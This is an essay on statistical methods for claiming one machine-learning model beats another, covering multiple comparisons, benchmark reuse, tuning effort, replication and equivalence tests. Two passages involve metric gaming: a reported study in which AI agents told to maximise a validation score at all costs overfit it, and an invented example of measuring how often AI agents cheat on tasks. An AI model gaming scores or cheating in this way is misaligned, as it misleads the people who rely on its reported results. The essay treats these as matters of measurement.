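Suppose she runs each configuration 34 times and B is 2 points better than all 20 versions of A. If she compared B with only one version, she would correctly pick B 95% of the time. With all 20, at least one outscores B in about a third of cases, so the probability of correct selection (PCS) falls to 66%. She would need almost 90 runs of each configuration to restore it to 95%. A significance test has the same problem. If all 21 configurations are equally good, the top-scoring version of A has about a 21% chance of a significant lead over B, compared with 2.5% for a version she named in advance.

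If she chose A from the 20 versions using one set of seeds and questions, then compared it with B on a fresh set, the final comparison has only two candidates, and she does not have to count every idea she ever had. The earlier search affects how good A is, but it does not inflate A's scores in the final comparison.

### Candidates designed after seeing the scores

Fresh data solve the problem only the first time a developer uses them. Developers usually look at a test score, change the model and test it again on the same questions, so the new candidate depends on the old scores.

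Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, explain why this invalidates the usual calculation. If a developer fixes k models in advance and tests them on n questions, the probability that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k exp(−2ε²n).

For 100 models, about 1,660 questions are enough to keep every score within 5 points of its true mean with 95% probability. The bound applies Hoeffding's inequality to each model separately, which requires the model to be independent of the questions. A model designed in response to earlier scores on those questions is not independent of them.

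An attacker can score well above chance on a benchmark using only random answers. For example, they could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to 500 yes-or-no questions and keep the roughly 500 sets that score above 50%. Taking the majority answer to each question from the kept sets combines their slight advantages on these particular questions and gives a score of about 79%, although the same method would score 50% on new questions.

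Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what a developer can learn from each submission. The organiser chooses a step size η. If a new model beats the best score so far by more than η, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, only about 1/η submissions can set a new record, which limits how many different histories a developer could see. Blum and Hardt count those histories and apply the bound above to every model that could appear in any of them.

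With k submissions, the error in the best score is then at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas with ordinary scoring it can grow like √k. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not every submission's score. It is also too weak for most benchmarks, because with η at 5 points and 100 submissions, the bound requires more than 40,000 questions to keep the error within 10 points with 95% probability.

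In practice, reused benchmarks have been much more reliable than the worst case would suggest. When researchers collected new test images for well-known vision benchmarks, models scored lower but ranked in largely the same order. Blum and Hardt's suggested explanation is that researchers who respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best are effectively using the Ladder.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this explanation is weaker for benchmarks that report several scores. Suppose one model scores 90% on mathematics and 10% on code, the next scores 60% on both, and the last scores 10% on mathematics and 90% on code. The last model doesn't set a record for the average, but it is the best of the three for a user who cares mostly about code. With many possible weightings, many more submissions can set a record, and each record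 reveals something about the test questions. In the worst case, the number of questions needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √k.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked recorded results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission combined two models and chose between them for each prompt by a random rule. The final submission followed the majority vote of the rules that had received good feedback. They counted it as a false winner if it ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, this happened in 0.8% to 76% of trials, depending on the benchmark. When the attacker saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task, it happened in 88% to 100%. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and they leave open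 how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer evidence that ordinary development rarely does. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. In one experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. Their models were as good as or better than those of agents that saw full scores. After T submissions, the number of ways in which j improvements could have occurred is N = C(T − 1, j − 1), because the first submission always counts as an improvement. The error in the score of the jth record is then at most

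√(ln(2N/α_j) / (2n)),

where α_j is the share of the error probability that they assign to that record. With 50 submissions, 5,000 questions and a total error probability of 5%, this is 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 points for the seventh.

The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent had to rebuild the model from a short description. For honest searches, a 32-token description was enough to largely reproduce the results.

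The developer can therefore argue that moderate reuse probably did little harm, particularly if she saw only overall scores, but she can't attach 95% confidence to that argument. A final test on questions not used in development would justify the usual calculation again.

### Unequal tuning

Developers usually know their own method better than its rivals, and often spend more effort on it. Suppose methods A and B are equally good, and the true mean scores of each method's hyperparameter settings have a standard deviation of 2 points. A's developer tries 50 settings of A and five of B. If she identifies the best setting she tried for each method, A's will be about 2.2 points better on average. A selection procedure would then correctly pick A's configuration, but the claim that A is the better method would be false.

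Omi and colleagues found such a reversal among control algorithms. On 49 shared datasets, BCQ did better than IQL when both used the settings their developers recommended or the closest available ones. After extensive tuning of both, IQL did better. Simple imitation of the recorded behaviour, which often comes near the bottom of published leaderboards, rose to the middle.

More seeds would not have revealed this. In 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset tested, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds. On the continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 of about 200 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A search can therefore find a good setting for each algorithm before it reliably shows which algorithm is better.

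Choosing hyperparameters by test score is bad practice, but it can do little harm to a comparison if every model is tuned the same way. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure the effect. They compared eight architectures on each of five benchmarks and tried 30 random settings per run. Choosing on the test set raised an architecture's average score by between 0.08 and 2.81 points. When only one architecture was tuned this way, it overtook a rival in 18 of the 40 cases. When all of them were, this happened in only two cases, and the top architecture stayed the same on every benchmark. In those two cases, the architectures that switched places were less than a third of a point apart, well within the variation between runs.

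Random search tries each setting independently, so it adapts less to the test set than a researcher who studies each score before choosing the next setting. Fregonara and colleagues warn that choosing settings this second way could overfit more. Their result supports comparing equally inflated scores, but the scores remain too high.

If the developer claims only that this version of A beats this version of B, equal tuning is unnecessary. A customer choosing between two finished products may want that comparison. A claim that method A is better than method B requires tuning both with the same number of trials, equally wide search ranges and the same computing budget.

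### Whether a significant result would replicate

Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, calculated that when an experiment gives a p-value just under 0.05, an exact repeat with new data has only about a one-half probability of also being significant. Readers often assume that a repeat of a significant experiment would probably be significant too.

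If the test statistic is normal, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a lead of 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap equals that lead, a repeat of the evaluation has a 50% chance of producing a larger lead, which it needs to be significant. For a p-value of 0.01, Berrar gives a probability of about 75% that the repeat is significant.

He recommends a threshold of about 0.003 to reach 95%. That threshold comes from his two designs, which compare classifiers across many datasets or by cross-validation. If we compare two averages with normal noise and many runs, the same reasoning requires a lead of 1.96 + 1.645 ≈ 3.6 standard errors, or a p-value of about 0.0003.

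These estimates of the probability of replication are very uncertain. In Berrar's cross-validation example, a p-value of 0.0028 gives an estimate of 95%, but the interval around it runs from 42% to 100%. The estimates are also calculated as if the observed lead were the true gap, which makes them too optimistic if the developer reports a comparison because A scored highest. The true probability of replication is the power of the experiment, whatever the first p-value was. With 34 runs of each configuration and a true gap of 2 points, that probability is 38%.

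A selection is easier to reproduce than a claim that one model is better, because it requires less of each result. If the probability of correct selection (PCS) is 95% for two configurations, two independent evaluations pick the same one about 90% of the time.

### Claiming that there is no difference

Sometimes the developer wants to claim that a cheaper method is just as good. A nonsignificant difference does not show this, because an experiment with two or three runs would miss most differences. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) explains how to test such a claim and how many runs the test needs.

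The developer chooses a margin δ in advance, the smallest difference that would change her decision. She then runs two one-sided tests, one to show that A is less than δ worse than B and the other to show that it is less than δ better. If both are significant at the 5% level, she can claim that A and B are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −δ and δ.

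If the true means are equal, the number of runs for a power of π is approximately

n = 2σ²(z₁₋α + z₍₁₊π₎/₂)²/δ²,

where z_q is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. The next table uses this formula to compare three statements, again with σ = 5 points and a difference of 2 points.

| Statement | What the experiment achieves | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| "We will use A" | Picks the better one 95% of the time if the gap is 2 points | 34 |
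| "A is better than B" | Shows it 80% of the time if the gap is 2 points | 99 |
| "A and B are within 2 points" | Shows it 80% of the time if they are equal | 108 |

The last figure is a best case. If the true gap is 1 point, showing that it is below 2 points takes about 310 runs of each.

Knopov and Shvai applied this to an earlier study by Knopov, which compared two ways of training an image model with two runs each. The methods differed by only 0.006 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well the model tells unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, far beyond the margin of 0.01. Even if the methods were identical, the experiment had only about a 3% chance of showing that their difference was within the margin. About 12 runs of each method would be needed for 80% power, but two runs of each give such an imprecise estimate of σ that the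 number needed could be anywhere from four to several hundred or more.

They also analyzed the MultiBERTs, a public collection of 25 separately trained copies of the language model BERT. They compared two learning rates for fine-tuning and, separately, one million steps of initial training with two million. The three tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). Both versions in each pair started from the same seed. Differences are the first version's accuracy minus the second's, in percentage points.

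| Comparison | Task | Pairs | Difference | 90% interval | Within 1 point? | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower or higher learning rate | MNLI | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| | SST-2 | 25 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | Undecided | Yes |
| | RTE | 25 | 9.8 | 7.4 to 12.3 | No | No |
| One or two million steps | MNLI | 5 | −0.94 | −1.14 to −0.73 | Undecided | Yes |
| | SST-2 | 5 | −1.01 | −1.37 to −0.65 | Undecided | Yes |
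| | RTE | 5 | 4.0 | −1.3 to 9.4 | Undecided | Undecided |

On MNLI, the interval for the difference between the two learning rates excludes zero, so the lower one is better, but the two are equivalent within 1 point. Readers need both the interval and the equivalence margin to know whether the difference matters. On RTE, scores varied so much between runs that showing equivalence within 1 point would take 636 runs of each version.

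A short pilot experiment can provide an estimate of σ, but the estimate is often too low. With five pilot runs of each method, Knopov and Shvai's formula produced experiments that succeeded 60% to 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Using an upper confidence limit for the variance raised this to 78% to 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs. They also warn that if a method occasionally fails completely, a few runs may include no failure, and the test can then indicate equivalence far too often.

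### Two invented examples

Two invented examples show how a reader can apply the premises to published results. In the first, a company tests AI agents on 100 freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which judges consider the agent's work at least as good as a professional's. The company's new model scores 41%, and its previous model and a competitor's model each score 21%.

A gap of 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance. If the projects are independent, about 40 of them would be enough to make it significant at the 5% level. Undisclosed attempts would not explain the gap either, because picking the best of ten equally good settings of the new model would inflate its score by at most about 8 points, and by less if the settings succeed on the same projects.

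Equal treatment matters more for the comparison with the competitor's model. If that model had less time, fewer tools or software that suited the company's own models better, some of the 20 points would be due to that. This is less of a concern for the comparison with the previous model, since the company knows how to get good results from both of its own models. The results therefore strongly support the claim that the new model did much better on these projects as the company ran them. Claiming that it is better at freelance work in general also requires the projects to be representative of such work.

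In the second example, a tester measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks, using 25 scenarios with 40 runs each. Model A cheats in 10 of its 1,000 runs, or 1%, and model B in 40, or 4%. If the runs were independent, the gap would be more than four standard errors from zero.

For a claim about new scenarios, however, the sample size is 25, the number of scenarios tested. All 40 of B's cheating cases could come from a single scenario in which it cheated every time. The gap of 3 points would then have a standard error of at least 3 points, and more runs of the same scenarios would not reduce it. If the same gap came equally from ten scenarios, the standard error would be about 0.8 points and the evidence would be strong. A sign test, which counts only which model cheated more in each scenario, needs at least six scenarios that all favour A to be significant at the 5% level.

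A reader therefore needs the cheating rates for each scenario to judge whether A generally cheats less than B. A much larger difference can be clear without those rates. For example, a third model that cheated in 63% of its runs must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios.

### What a report has to state

A reader can judge a claim that A is better than B if the report gives:

- the exact claim, including any margin δ and whether the developer chose it before seeing the data;
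- what she redrew for each replication and what she kept fixed;
- the number of runs, questions and groups of related questions, and the rule for stopping;
- the difference between A and B with a confidence interval, and the standard deviation between runs;
- how many versions of each she tried, and which data she used to discard the others;
- how often she consulted the test set during development, and whether she saw overall scores or detailed results;
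- the number of tuning trials, search ranges and computing budget for each side;
- the score of every run on every question or scenario, so that readers can choose a different unit of replication.

A developer comparing two training recipes could report most of this in a few sentences. She could write that she tried 30 settings of each recipe on separate validation data, then trained the best setting of each with 99 new seeds, a number she had fixed in advance. She tested every model once on the same 2,000 questions, which she had not used before. Recipe A led by 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.5 points for new seeds on those questions. A reader who cares about other questions would know that this interval is too narrow and could calculate a wider one from the published scores.
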